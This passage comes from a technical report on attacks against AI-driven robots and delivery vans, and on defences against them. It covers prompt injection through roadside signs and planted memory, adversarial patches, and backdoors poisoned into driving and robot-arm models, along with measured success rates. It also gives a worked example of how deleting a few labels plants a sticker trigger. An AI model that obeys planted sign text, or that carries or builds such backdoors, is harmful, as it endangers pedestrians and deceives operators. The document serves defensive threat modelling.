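where $p$ is the developer's written prompt and $I$ is the camera image. The functions $f_t$ and $f_v$ convert the prompt and the image into numbers in one shared space, and the language model $f_l$ produces the answer $y$ from both. If the image contains a sign, the sign's words enter the same space as the developer's. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which words, or what those people had the right to decide.

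Prompt injection exploits this gap with text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. An attacker can type the text into the robot's interface or leave it where the model will read it later, such as in the robot's memory, in a document the robot retrieves, or on a sign like the false "road closed" sign discussed earlier. *ICR-Drive* (2026) adds that errors from a misread instruction can compound as the vehicle drives, ending in a wrong route or a traffic violation, so tests should run in closed-loop simulation.

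An attacker who plants text in a vehicle's memory can affect its driving long afterwards. In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) study vehicles whose AI components have memory, pursue goals and use outside tools. In their design, a "personal agent" interprets the user's wishes, a "driving strategy agent" proposes behaviour, and fixed rules check each proposal against physical and legal limits. They planted one sentence in the personal agent's memory, saying that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. Across eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the trip was urgent.

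These speeds all passed the safety rules because they were physically safe. The experiment used the language model Llama 3.1 to produce target speeds and involved no real vehicle, but the weakness doesn't depend on the model, because a check that rejects only dangerous speeds won't reject a needlessly slow one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory is also a privacy risk, since an attacker may be able to extract its contents.

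### A threat model for a language-guided robot

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied STRIDE to a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model. They drew two trust boundaries. One encloses a nearby server that assembles prompts, stores memory and turns plans into commands, and the other encloses the robot. The language model runs in another company's cloud, outside both boundaries. The analysis covers six crossing points:

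| Crossing point | What passes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Tasks in plain language, status reports | A harmful instruction inside an ordinary task |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans back | Someone replaces a safe plan in transit |
| Outside camera and server | Video of the workspace | Text in view becomes part of the prompt |
| External services and the server or cloud model | Maps, weather, documents | A false document changes the plan |
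| Server and robot, by radio | Commands out, sensor data back | Someone replays a command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, sensor readings in | Deceptive signs, patches, false lidar points |

Nagaraja and colleagues sort the threats into three classes: conventional cyber threats such as stolen passwords and intercepted messages, adversarial threats such as patches and altered sensor data, and conversational threats such as prompt injection. Security staff usually look these up in separate catalogues, but in this robot all three can occur at the same crossings. On the radio link, for instance, an attacker could alter a command, disturb the sensor data, or rely on the link to carry words that the robot's camera has picked up.

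The paper then traces three attack chains that end in physical movement.

The shortest attack path begins with a user who submits a harmful instruction as a normal task. The server checks its format, adds it to the prompt and sends it to the cloud model. If the model returns an unsafe plan, the server converts it into commands, which the robot carries out. In the paper's attack tree, an AND node requires three conditions: the system accepts the instruction, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the robot moves. The third condition holds because no component between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe.

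In another chain, an attacker places text in view of the outside camera. The server's vision software describes the scene, the description goes into the prompt, and the language model treats the attacker's words as an instruction. The attacker can thus replace the robot's whole plan, whereas the same scene might cause a conventional detector to misclassify an object.

The remaining chain bypasses the server's defences. While planning, the cloud model itself consults an outside service, which returns a false site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance in the area. The server receives only the finished plan and has no record of the exchange. Any of the three chains could also leave text in the server's memory that would influence later plans without further effort from the attacker.

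Nagaraja and colleagues did not test a robot, but they support each chain with attacks from earlier research. The architecture they modeled lacks a plan check, which a real robot may or may not have, but their method shows where to add one.

The analysis treats the language model as an untrusted adviser, which is a sensible default. But it excludes poisoned training data and tampering with the model's supply chain because the robot's operator doesn't control a third party's model. These attacks could still occur, even if the operator couldn't fix the model. An operator that trains its own model doesn't have this reason to exclude them, particularly since researchers have planted backdoors in vision-language-action models. The analysis also excludes groups of robots, attackers who start with privileged access, and attackers with nation-state capabilities.

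### Signs that give orders

Burbano and colleagues measured how often a sign could change a model's decision. They assumed an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but who can send the model test images and knows the developer's prompt. An automated search chose the wording and colours of each sign. They tested GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, both old models by late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

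The researchers set three tasks. In the driving task, the model had to answer questions from the research system DriveLM about street photographs and then choose an action, for example at a crossing with pedestrians on it. In the landing task, a drone had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone had to find a police car, and the attacker put a misleading label on an ordinary car. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the results on images that the search had not used.

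| Task | GPT-4o, no sign → sign | InternVL2.5, no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |

The raw success rates overstate the sign's effect on InternVL2.5. In the driving task, the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without the sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5% for tracking, but its results table lists 92.0% and 92.5% on the images used in the search.

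These figures measure model-level success. The best system-level evidence comes from a closed-loop drone simulation, in which the drone always landed on the clear roof when no sign was in view. When the hazardous roof had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even as its height, its angle and the lighting changed.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car while another robot blocked its way. GPT-4o wrongly output a decision to proceed 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other robot, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The rates for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The runs without an attack had no sign, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the command from the effect of having any sign there. A sign with neutral words would have been a better baseline.

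GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that the words did matter. It noted the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. Because the model had already recognised the danger, better object detection would not have corrected this decision, but a separate rule against driving into an obstacle could have.

For *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) asked the industry in February how far this applies to vehicles on the road. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, replied that the attack would matter only if a vision-language-action model alone handled sensing and control. Its own system has a separate component that evaluates each proposed plan and can switch to an alternative. The system also gives less weight to a new sign that other cars have not followed. An unnamed source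 at a self-driving company said that no production car yet relied solely on a vision-language model.

Mobileye has an obvious interest in that answer, but the technical point is sound. If a sign directed a car into pedestrians, radar or lidar could still detect them. These sensors offer less protection when a sign directs a vehicle the wrong way down an empty street, because there is no obstacle to detect. A map could catch that mistake, unless the sign appears to announce temporary roadworks.

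### Patches against language-based driving systems

An attacker can also use a patch with no readable words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tested such patches on three driving systems in the CARLA simulator. A patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing was meant to make the system recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and one on a billboard beside a motorway-style road was meant to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier.

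| System | Crossing | Highway | Combined | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive (Omni-L) | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

Each figure is the share of video frames in which the system recommended the unsafe action, not a crash rate. The combined results lie within 2.5 percentage points of each other, about the size of their stated uncertainty, so they don't support a ranking. Fernandez and colleagues attribute various differences to how each system connects vision with language, but they didn't test this by changing those connections one at a time.

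The systems' written descriptions are more informative. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it. For LeapVAD, which has a component for identifying critical objects, the share fell from 95% to 48%. Fernandez and colleagues note that even this partial detection did not lead to safe actions. Detection and response can therefore fail separately, as they did with the signs.

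The paper also reports that attacks lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames, half a second apart, and concludes that requiring agreement across several frames would not help. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the patches failed beyond 30 metres and closer than 5 metres. At the highway test's 85 km/h, a car covers the 25 metres in between in about one second, or two or three frames.

Evidence on patches is mixed. Burbano and colleagues tested one against a different vision-language model in the landing task, with full access to the model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40%. The models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the van's operator shouldn't assume that a 75% success rate carries over to another system. Neither experiment included a random pattern of the same size as a control.

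Other researchers have tried to stop robots' language models from refusing harmful requests, and have sometimes got the robots to carry them out.

### Where research is thin

Liu and colleagues counted studies of robots and other physical agents that use large AI models, up to 15 August 2026. They found 58 attack records and 61 defence records, and assigned them to twelve attack surfaces. One study can appear under several surfaces, so the columns add up to more than those totals.

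| Attack surface | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Sensors and perception | 29 | 20 |
| The robot's record of its surroundings and position | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
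| Actions, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | 5 | 18 |

Half of the attack studies involve perception, and half involve actions. Three-quarters of the defence studies protect the action stage, where a final check can stop a bad command whatever caused it. Few studies cover memory, communication between robots, or middleware (the software that carries messages between a robot's programs).

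Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure academic interest, not risk. Experiments on images and actions attract researchers because they are comparatively easy to score, but a surface with few papers may still be important in deployed systems. The gaps do overlap with the paths in the STRIDE analysis, where the cloud model consults outside services and the server keeps a memory that could preserve an attack. If a fleet of vans shared memories or road reports, its operator would find few tested defences in the literature and would have to do more testing itself.

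### Separating authority from content

A filter for suspicious text, the most obvious defence, can miss a harmful sign because the sign can contain ordinary words. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the model's decision, so a filter built for English would miss some attacks. Ignoring all text would stop the van from reading a road worker's handwritten sign. Requiring proof of identity works in a closed setting, such as a home where the robot knows the residents, but not on a public street.

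Liu and colleagues propose attaching a record to each piece of information, with its source, its age, evidence that nobody has altered it, and what it may influence. The record of origin is called provenance. The planner can then use a sentence as information without accepting it as an order. For the van, the permissions might look like this:

| Source | May influence | May not influence |
|---|---|---|
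| Operator, over an authenticated link | Destination, route and speed policy | The minimum braking distance |
| Customer's delivery note | Where to stop at the address | The route to it, or the driving speed |
| Sign beside the road | Slowing, stopping, or a detour the map allows | Whether to brake for a person |
| Memory or retrieved document | Suggestions for the planner | Driving commands or safety limits |

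A model may follow text from a sign even when the prompt labels it as sign text, so the operator needs to enforce the permissions in other software. For instance, one model could read signs and report only entries from a fixed list, such as "road closed ahead", so that the component that chooses the route never receives the original words. This loses some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. It also doesn't work for an end-to-end model that turns the whole image into movement, so most of the protection there has to come from limits on the output.

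Memory needs similar treatment. Liu and colleagues suggest quarantining new entries, checking them before storage, letting them expire and keeping a way to undo them. In the 45 km/h case, a record of the sentence's source would at least have shown that it did not come from a mechanic or diagnostic system. Such records also help after an accident. Nagaraja and colleagues found no tamper-evident logs in the robot they modelled, so investigators could not have determined whether a user, the language model or a false sensor reading caused a movement.

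The permissions still let the parcel thief stop the van by holding up a sign. The operator could limit how long an unverified sign can keep the van stopped before the van asks remote staff for help, but no setting removes the conflict between obeying real road workers and ignoring fake ones.

### Checking plans before the deadline

A separate program can test each plan against fixed rules before the van acts on it. Some systems in Liu and colleagues' survey translate safety requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. A rule for the van could be

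$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{person in path} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{proceed})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". The checker would reject any plan to move forward while a person is in the way, whatever a sign says.

The rule is only as reliable as its input. If the van's lidar supplies "person in path", the rule blocks the attack by sign. If the vision-language model supplies it, the rule can fail against a patch like the one that removed the pedestrian from most of Dolphins' descriptions. A second language model acting as a judge has a similar weakness when it reads the same images, and it may share the first model's flaws. Checking an action by predicting its result with a learned world model can also fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a confident but wrong prediction can make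 an unsafe action look certified.

The operator can limit individual actions as well as the plan. The language model might have access to only a few driving functions, each with a permitted range for speed, steering and distance. These limits also catch commands with dangerous numbers when the model's explanation sounds harmless. They don't catch a safe-looking command that serves the wrong purpose, as the memory experiment showed. To catch those, the operator needs to check the van's behavior against its assigned job, for example with an alarm that goes off when its speed stays far below normal without a recorded reason.

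All these checks take time. As an illustration, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 8.3 metres while a language model spends one second judging a plan, but only about 8 centimetres while a simple rule runs for 10 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues say that large models are too slow to judge every rapid control action, and Eslami and Yu argue for keeping a fixed, rule-based check because more elaborate ones cause delay. Neither paper measures the delay.

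Liu and colleagues propose running checks at different speeds. Fast geometric rules would check every command, while a large model would review the plan less often, or when something unusual happened. For the van, the slow review suits decisions that can wait, such as accepting a changed delivery point, following an unfamiliar detour or storing a new memory. Braking for a pedestrian can't wait, so it should never depend on a language model's approval. If the slow review misses its deadline, the van should reject the new plan and continue with the last approved one, as long as the fast rules still allow it.

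## How can training data and models be poisoned?

Poisoning happens while people are collecting data or training a model, whereas patches, false signals and misleading signs act on a van that is already on the road. The effect of poisoning can stay dormant in the weights for months.

### Four ways to corrupt a model

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general, make it fail in one chosen situation, or plant a backdoor. They can also change the model's weights after training.

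| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where they can act | What an ordinary test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Many labels or recordings | Public datasets, labelling contractors | Lower accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Examples of one situation, such as cyclists at dusk | The same places, and scenes staged in front of the vans' cameras | An error, if the test includes that situation |
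| Backdoor | Examples that pair a trigger with wrong behaviour, or the training procedure | Datasets, contractors, pretrained models, simulators | Usually nothing, unless the trigger is present |
| Weight tampering | Numbers in the finished model | The model store or the van's computer | Nothing, if the change responds only to a trigger |

General degradation is the easiest to notice because release tests measure accuracy. It can still cost the operator a week's release.

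Kiribuchi and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning. They also list Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for Rowhammer.

An attacker may need to change only a small fraction of a trained model's weights to plant a backdoor. The attack in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) replaces a narrow strip of the network, often one neuron or channel per layer, with a tiny network that recognises the backdoor's trigger. The attacker can reuse the tiny network against other models with the same architecture, but first needs a way to run commands on the machine that holds the weights. The operator can detect the change by checking the weights against a cryptographic hash taken before the tampering.

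### How training builds a backdoor

Suppose the van's training set has 100,000 clips, and 20,000 of them show a cyclist. The labelling contractor's resentful employee finds the 200 cyclist clips in which a certain sticker happens to be visible, and deletes the cyclist labels from those clips. The attack changes only the labels, not the images, and affects 0.2% of the clips.

Now take a very simple detector that gives each clip containing a cyclist a score $s$ and turns it into a probability $p$ that a cyclist is present:

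$$s = 4 + vt, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the sticker is in view and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is a weight that training can adjust. If $v$ starts at zero, the detector gives every cyclist a probability of 98.2%. Training works by reducing a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ when the label says "cyclist" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. At $v = 0$, the penalty is about 0.018 for a clean clip and about 4.02 for a poisoned one.

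| Weight on the sticker | Penalty from 19,800 honest clips | Penalty from 200 poisoned clips |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 0$ | 359 | 804 |
| $v = -8$ | 359 | 4 |

The poisoned clips are only 1% of the cyclist clips but account for more than two-thirds of the penalty, because the detector already handles the others well. Training can reduce the penalty by changing $v$, which doesn't affect the honest clips because none contains the sticker. Lowering every cyclist's score could also reduce it, but the detector would then do worse on the honest clips. With $v$ at −8, the detector gives a cyclist near the sticker a probability of only 1.8%.

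On clips without the sticker, this detector scores exactly as well as a clean one. It can even score higher if the test clips come from the same contractor. About 20 in every 10,000 of those clips would carry the employee's false labels, and the poisoned detector's output would match them. A clean detector would classify those 20 clips correctly, but they would be marked as errors, lowering its score by 0.2 percentage points.

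In a real network, filters rather than a single weight can become dedicated to detecting a trigger such as a sticker. *BadNets* (2017) identified such filters after planting a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector without changing its architecture.

Networks don't always learn the association between a trigger and the attacker's chosen behavior so readily. In one test, *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used the reflection of a bicycle as a trigger to slow the model down with needlessly long answers. The attack worked 2.87% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned, and 70.92% with 20% poisoned. Analysts can therefore infer little about the danger from a poisoning rate unless they also record the trigger and the model.

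### Measured attacks on driving models and robots

Some driving systems use a world model, which predicts the next camera frames and passes its prediction to a planner. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a world model with edited clips from a public driving dataset. They added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of a clip and left the next four unchanged. The model learned to predict that this rider would vanish, and the planner then drove on as if the road were clear. They did not alter the recorded driving used to train the planner, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

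In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars as the backdoor trigger, for example two cars overtaking the victim at the same moment. The victim then turned sharply left or braked. They tested the attack in a simulator that gave the driving model positions and speeds instead of camera images.

The strongest recent result for robots is *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four vision-language-action models so that a robot arm would ignore its instruction when it saw a particular object and put that object on a plate. The paper tested the attack in simulation and on a physical arm.

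| Experiment | Share poisoned | Trigger | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | 2.5% | Rider edited into images | 70.0% | 12.5% with a clean model |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | Rider edited into images | 86.2% | 12.5% with a clean model |
| Chen and colleagues, left turn | 10% | Simulated cars | 56–100% of drives failed | 0–23% with a clean model and no trigger |
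| Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | Simulated object | 78.2% | 15.5% with the best earlier method |
| Huang and colleagues, physical arm | About 1% | Real blue cup | 57.5% | No clean model tested with the cup |

Only the last row involves a physical trigger. In that experiment, the robot learned each task from 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. It failed its original task in 90% of runs with the cup present and 40% of runs without it, so the backdoor does not explain all the failures.

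Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do what the attacker wants. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the two earlier targeted methods achieved the attacker's goal in only 8–18% of simulated runs, averaged for each model, but made the robot fail its original task in 70–94%. In two sets of stage-by-stage tests, the robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object but then failed at a later step, such as releasing it. A backdoor this unreliable may still be enough for a parcel thief who only wants the van to stop.

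Shuai and colleagues counted unsafe planned paths rather than crashes, because they did not run a closed-loop test. The poisoned world models scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and planned-path accuracy, so a release test based on those two scores would have ranked them higher.

Other attacks use triggers that an inspector would struggle to spot. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an ordinary object in the scene as its trigger, and selects existing recordings in which the object is in that state. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's starting position. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a physical object with a phrase in the instruction. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks a driving question-answering model with graffiti and triggers that cross languages. Removing unfamiliar objects from the scene would not defend against all of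 these attacks.

### VillainNet and adaptable models

Some models can change size while they run. A "SuperNet" is one set of shared weights that contains many smaller networks, up to $10^{19}$ in some designs. A car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand GPU hours, which gives companies a reason to start from one that someone else trained.

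*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, ACM CCS 2025) hid a backdoor in one chosen subnetwork of a SuperNet. This is difficult because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned a SuperNet in the usual way, nearly every subnetwork responded to the trigger, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them. VillainNet instead penalises the spread of the backdoor during training, with a heavier penalty for subnetworks that differ more from the target.

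The attacker must control the training process and know both the SuperNet's architecture and the rules the vehicle uses to select a subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access by publishing a poisoned pretrained model, working inside the company, or infecting its training servers.

The attack was tested on two SuperNets, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, and a collection of German traffic signs. A coloured square stamped on 10% of the training images served as the trigger. When the targeted subnetwork was active, the attack succeeded 93.6–99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75.0–99.6% on the traffic signs, so the paper's headline figure of about 99% describes the better cases. The backdoor sometimes affected other subnetworks too, and in one test a subnetwork that was not the target responded to the trigger 72.3% of the time.

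Georgia Tech's announcement of the research describes hackers taking control of a self-driving taxi and threatening its passengers. The experiments tested classification of still images, without a vehicle or a planner.

The paper's other main figure is a 66-fold increase in the work needed to check for a backdoor. The researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those that responded unusually strongly to the trigger. If a share $q$ of subnetworks reveals the backdoor, a defender has to test an average of $1/q$ subnetworks to find one that does. This average ranged from about 15 to 250 across the results, with a mean of 66.

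An average search is not a reliable one. To have a 95% chance of finding the backdoor, the defender must test

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

subnetworks. That is about 200 when $q$ is 1/66 and about 750 when it is 1/250. The calculation also assumes that the test recognises the backdoor whenever it examines an affected subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues could use the real trigger to count the affected subnetworks, but a defender would not know it.

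However, if the van's software only ever selects six subnetworks, the operator can test those six thoroughly and block the rest. This makes the search smaller, but an attacker who knows the selection rules will have targeted one of the six, and the trigger will be no easier to find.

### Who could get this access?

Huang et al. and Oygenblik et al. assume an attacker who controls the training itself, as the supplier of a pretrained model would. The attacker in Shuai et al. only needs to get edited clips into the training set.

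Chen and colleagues present their attacker as a labelling contractor and give evidence that developers of autonomous driving systems use such contractors. The company Scale AI is credited for labels in the driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Outside workers therefore handle the data, but this is not evidence that any of them have tampered with it. The attack also involves inserting complete drives and changing the recorded actions and rewards, which a worker who only draws boxes around cyclists could not normally do.

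Control of training may matter less to an attacker than the design of the trigger object. On one set of simulated tasks, Huang and colleagues' full method, which combines their training method with a carefully designed trigger object, succeeded 86.4% of the time. The success rate was 68.8% with the same object and ordinary shared training, but 20.4% with their training method and a plain object. An attacker needs knowledge of the model to design the trigger, and can get it when the model's weights are public. The paper did not separately test an attacker who could insert data but had no influence over training.

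The number of samples an attacker must poison also depends on the size of the dataset. In a set of 200 demonstrations for one robot task, 1% is two bad demonstrations, which one person could record in minutes. In the dataset that Shuai and colleagues used, 5% is about 1,400 clips.

These experiments begin with the poisoned examples already in the training set. Huang and colleagues, Shuai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do not measure how many would have survived the earlier selection and labelling, and that number largely determines whether an outsider has a chance. If an attacker needs a share $f$ of a training set of $D$ clips, and a share $r$ of what they supply gets through, they must supply

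$$N = \frac{fD}{r}$$

clips. The contractor's employee works on clips that the operator has already selected, so $r$ is close to 1, and 200 altered clips are enough for the example above. Suppose instead that an outsider stages scenes in the street and the operator keeps one recording in a thousand. The outsider would then need 200,000 recordings to get 200 into the training set.

Developers look for unusual or badly handled scenes to train on, as Waymo does with its automated critic, so an outsider's strange staged scene may be more likely to be selected than a normal one. If the operator uses a model to label the clips, a patch that hides a cyclist from that model also produces a false label, so the outsider needs no accomplice. If people label the clip correctly, however, it instead teaches the next detector to recognise cyclists near the patch.

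Staging may work better against a planner that learns from the fleet's own driving. If the parcel thief repeatedly makes vans stop by putting the same box at the kerb, and the recordings are used in training as examples of good driving, the next planner may learn to stop for that box. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the threat model because the thief needs no access to the operator's computers. The vanishing rider would be harder to stage, because a real rider doesn't disappear between frames unless something blocks the view.

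Simulators give an insider or supplier more reach. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues warn that one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned training clips, which then affect models that were never exposed to the original attack. They also describe a final backdoor stage in which the system stores the result of an attack as legitimate experience. For the van, that would mean training on a recording in which it drove past a cyclist without slowing, as if this were normal driving.

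### Finding and removing poison

**Provenance records.** The operator can record where each clip came from, who edited and labelled it, and which models trained on it. These records reduce the cleanup needed after poison is discovered, though they don't reveal the poison itself. If the contractor's employee labelled 3,000 clips, the operator can relabel those 3,000 and leave the other 97,000 alone. The records also need to cover pretrained models and simulators, because a model can inherit a backdoor from either.

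**Dataset checks.** A second labeller from a different company would probably notice the missing cyclists but not the vanishing rider, because that fault is in the sequence of images. Checking those clips for objects that disappear while still in open view would be better, although Shuai and colleagues did not test this.

Chen and colleagues tested two defences. One smoothed the recorded paths before training. This cut the share of failed drives from 100% to 21–31% when the backdoor made the car brake, but every drive still failed when the backdoor made it turn left. The other defence, DP-SGD, limits the effect of unusual examples on training and adds random noise. With DP-SGD, all the drives still failed, probably because the poisoned examples did not have an abnormal effect on training.

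A defender can search for a backdoor's trigger by testing many objects and patterns to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. The search is easier if the backdoor also responds to things that resemble the trigger. In Shuai and colleagues' tests with 5% poisoning, a rider in blue set off the unsafe behaviour 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4% of the time, so a tester who tried different cyclists might have noticed a problem.

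Attackers can narrow the trigger by adding training examples that pair almost-correct triggers with normal driving. When Chen and colleagues did this, the failure rate from almost-correct triggers fell from 78–100% to 9–13% on the medium and hard routes. A search that tries only one overtaking car would then probably miss a backdoor that needs two.

**Retraining.** Further training on clean data seems an obvious cure, but the detector example shows why it can fail. Clean clips contain no sticker, so they give training no reason to change $v$. Huang and colleagues measured the effect in simulation:

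| Treatment | Original task succeeds without the trigger | Attacker's task succeeds with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps of clean training | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps of clean training | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| Compressing the camera images | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Blurring the camera images | 91.0% | 72.6% |

The longer training run lowered attack success by only 13 percentage points, and it also lowered normal performance by 5 points. Part of the drop in attack success may have occurred because the robot had become worse at handling objects.

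Correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger would be more effective, but the operator has to know the trigger first. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned clips also works in principle, but it requires a good provenance record and a starting model that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

A **runtime monitor** can catch the effect of a backdoor even if nobody finds the trigger. The lidar check that helps against patches can do this for the van, but it should not use the same training labels as the camera-based detector, because the employee could have poisoned both.

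Limits on speed and force would have done little to stop the attack on the robot arm, because the arm carried out a normal pick-and-place task with the wrong object. A useful monitor would have to compare the object in the gripper with the object named in the instruction. Neither the robot experiment nor the two driving experiments measured how often an independent monitor would have stopped the attack.

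### Entries for the van's threat model

These entries begin at the boundaries around the training store. The pretrained models include any model that the operator uses for automatic labelling.

| Entry | Attacker must have | Assumption that fails | Response to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker deletes labels when a sticker is in view | Write access to labels | A label describes its clip | Second labeller from another company; a record of every change |
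| Supplier provides edited clips | Control of recordings before delivery | A clip shows what the camera saw | Fingerprints taken at recording; checks for vanishing objects |
| Pretrained model contains a backdoor | Control of its training | Good test scores rule out hidden behaviour | Fewer permitted subnetworks; comparison with a model from another source |
| Simulator produces poisoned clips | Control of the simulator or its training data | Simulated traffic behaves like real traffic | Separate storage; a limit on each simulator's share |
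| Outsider stages repeated scenes | Props and regular access to a van's route | Fleet recordings are a fair sample | A limit on clips from one place; human review of unusual stops |
| Intruder alters finished weights | Ability to run commands where the weights are stored | The released model is the one that training produced | Fingerprint taken when training ends |

The operator should also keep the original recordings and a copy of the model from before each new supplier's data arrived. Each weekly retraining builds on the previous model, so without a saved copy there may be no clean model to start from by the time anyone discovers the sticker attack.

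## How can updates and onboard software be tampered with?

An attacker who can't reach the training store could still change what runs on the van after training ends. The weekly over-the-air update is the most valuable target, because one accepted package reaches every vehicle. A maintenance port or an unprotected channel between onboard programs usually gives access to one vehicle at a time, but it can expose secrets that the whole fleet shares.

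### What the update carries

Besides code and model weights, the van's update contains maps, calibration files and configuration files. Calibration files record the position and direction of each camera and lidar. Configuration files hold settings such as the detector's minimum confidence score for reporting a cyclist. Tampering with any of these can make the van drive dangerously even if its code and weights are unchanged.

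For example, if a calibration file gives a camera's direction wrongly by an angle $\theta$, the van misplaces an object at distance $d$ by about

$$e = d\tan\theta$$

At 30 metres, a two-degree error shifts a cyclist's apparent position sideways by about a metre. A falsified map would also weaken the van's defences against altered signs and drifting satellite position fixes, since both defences compare sensor data with the map.

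Calibration files are awkward to protect because each van has its own, and a workshop has to change it after replacing a camera. The workshop's tool therefore needs its own signing key, valid only for calibration files. The van can also check whether objects line up in its camera and lidar data before accepting the new values.

### From the build server to the van

An update passes through several stages, each with its own weaknesses. A build server assembles the files, and staff or an automated service signs them. A repository stores the signed package until the van downloads it by radio, verifies it and installs it.

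| Stage | What can go wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Build | An intruder swaps the weights before signing | Compare with a fingerprint taken when training ends |
| Signing | A thief steals a key and signs a forged package | Several signers, with keys kept offline |
| Storage | An intruder replaces a file in the repository | Signed records of each file's size and fingerprint |
| Transmission | Someone resends an old release or withholds a new one | Version numbers and expiry dates |
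| Verification | A weak onboard computer checks too little | A full check on a more powerful computer |
| Installation | The van installs parts that don't work together | A compatibility check before the next trip |

### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a hash $h$ of the file, which is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does, and uses a private key to turn it into a signature $\sigma$. The van holds only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them:

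$$h = H(\text{file}), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, h), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, h, \sigma) = \text{accept or reject}$$

The van's signature check confirms that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but it doesn't test whether the file is safe. If the labelling contractor's employee has planted a backdoor, the operator's staff will unknowingly sign the poisoned weights, and every van will accept them because the signature is valid.

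Uptane, the main open framework for vehicle updates, explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the build system. It recommends adding supply-chain tools such as in-toto, which keeps signed records of who carried out each build step. Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) also mentions Scudo, an optional addition for the same purpose. For the van, these records would have to cover labelling and training as well as the final build.

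The operator should also check that the file it signs is the one it tested. The training system can record the hash of the finished weights, the release tests can log the hash of the file they ran on, and the signers can refuse to sign a file unless its hash matches both.

### How Uptane divides the work

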